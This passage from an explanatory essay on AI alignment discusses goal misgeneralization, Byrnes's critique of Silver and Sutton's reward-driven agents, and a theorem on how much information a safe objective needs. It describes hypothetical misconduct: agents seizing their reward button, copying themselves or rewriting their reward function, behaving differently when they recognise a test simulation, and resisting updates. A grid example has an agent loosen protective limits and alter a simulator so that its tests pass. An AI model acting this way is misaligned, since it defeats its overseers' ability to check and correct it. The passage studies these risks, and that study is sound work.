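An agent can also fail when its reward is correct. **Goal misgeneralization** occurs when an agent learns a goal that matched the reward during training but differs from it in a new situation. For example, a dishwashing robot trained only in kitchens with the rack on the left might learn to put dishes on the left rather than in the rack.

In the kind of agent Silver and Sutton describe, a learned value function evaluates plans before the agent carries them out. Training makes it agree with the reward in familiar situations, but it may not agree elsewhere. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but they avoid it because of their learned values, so they never experience the reward that could change those values.

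Byrnes expects an agent that keeps learning to correct most errors of this kind. If the robot drops a plate to the left of the counter, it receives no reward and learns from the mistake. Byrnes makes exceptions for situations the agent deliberately avoids and for irreversible actions, such as copying itself to other computers or rewriting its own reward function. A behavioural *F* can detect misgeneralization in the situations it tests. In other situations, the error counts toward the extra loss from changed conditions in the earlier identity, and even a perfectly chosen *R* doesn't prevent it.

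### Reasons to expect correction to keep working

One commenter suggested that a supporter of Silver might respond that the sketch isn't sufficient, but that developers will have time to improve it before any AI can do irreparable harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, so developers can't count on finding one in time. The timing decides the matter, and neither side had evidence about it.

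Another commenter suggested that developers may have to solve gaming before agents can become extremely capable, because research agents' progress would stall if they learned to write papers that looked good but were wrong. Byrnes thinks developers could avoid this problem with a reward button that a person presses only when sure of the result, for example once a business run by the agent has made a billion dollars and the money is in the bank. The button requires agents that can learn from very sparse rewards. He expects it to work for many profitable tasks until an agent can seize the button. He expects it to fail for AI alignment research, because people often can't tell whether an argument in that field is correct.

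The button is a very simple outer objective. Byrnes therefore agrees with defenders of reward search that people can check many results they couldn't produce themselves. But a checkable *F* also helps developers train more capable agents, and he thinks a capable enough agent will take control of *F*.

Sutton responded to Byrnes on X within a day. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton had already argued, in a 2023 discussion, that giving advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. On that view, keeping every agent under its users' control isn't always the right aim.

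Silver has since made a different argument for safety. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, a 2026 WIRED article, he says that building agents inside simulations will let people see how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. People would again be free to discard a bad agent, and any harm it did in the simulation would not be real. But they would still be judging the agent by its observed behaviour, so the test has the blind spot Byrnes describes if an agent can recognise the simulation. Simulations can also mislead when the agent isn't being deceptive, as with DrEureka's robot, which ran well in simulation but couldn't walk outside it.

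### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent about what they want before the agent can safely maximise it. In their model, *r\** gives the true value of each outcome to the designer, from −1 to 1, and corresponds to *U*. The agent knows exactly how the world works, but instead of *r\** it maximises *r̂*, a written or learned objective that the designer fixes in advance. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes rather than actions, although an outcome can be a complete record of everything observed.

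An expected value counts as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold *V*<sup>†</sup> between two baselines. The first, *V*<sub>0</sub>, is the best expected value from acting with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, *V̄*, is the value when a fully capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to those wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula, so Marklund and colleagues take *V̄* to be far below *V*<sub>0</sub> and close to zero.

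Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that *r̂* must contain about *r\** to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

$$d(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximises the unrelated objective. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring it about, and *p* is the highest of these chances. The factor *d* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes the world will allow, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

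Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix this loophole after spotting it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

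Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With a threshold of 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 equal to 0.001, and *p* equal to one in a million, *d* is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For *d* alone to reach a terabyte, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Describing an outcome in full also takes more information than finding a safe one. If one outcome in 1,000 were safe, ten bits would be enough to pick one out. Safe outcomes may be as rare among all possible records of a power grid as the example assumes, but the theorem does not show that they are.

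The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, even when two outcomes are nearly identical. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, so *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this barely changes the bound, but their argument assumes that outcomes in the same group are equally attainable and, in effect, succeed or fail together. If one group were as broad as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, so *p* would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would fall to about 4 bits. Defining such a group precisely enough for a machine poses the same difficulty as writing *F*.

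The result is still a serious warning about simple outcome scores. A one-line *F* of 100 characters holds at most about 800 bits, far fewer than even the smaller estimate of 4 million bits. Searching for *R* doesn't make up the difference, because the only information the search can use about what the designer wants comes from *F*, the class of rewards and whatever information about people is already in a language model. The shortness that makes *F* easy to check could therefore make it unsafe for a sufficiently capable agent. This is not an argument for writing dense rewards by hand, since those are usually only a few lines longer.

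User feedback adds information over time. Someone who pressed a "good" or "bad" button once a minute for 16 hours a day would supply at most 960 bits a day, and would need more than 11 years to supply 4 million bits. But they would be judging what was happening, so they wouldn't have to cover every possibility in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to help for this reason, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Their theorem covers only fixed objectives, so it doesn't refute Silver and Sutton's proposal. If Byrnes is right, however, a capable agent would try to stop the updating, and if it succeeded, its objective would be fixed. The theorem also doesn't settle what happens with agents that stop learning before deployment, as most agents in the earlier cases did.

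A further theorem concerns agents with limited capability. The agent chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is spread evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. The restraint on language models has the same form, with λ equal to 1/τ. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information above zero, however small, some objective and some λ do better than *V*<sub>0</sub>, provided that the uninformed policies can differ in true value. The theorem doesn't show how to find that λ or how large the gain would be. Designers would probably have to raise λ gradually and watch what the agent does, which relies on their still being able to correct it.
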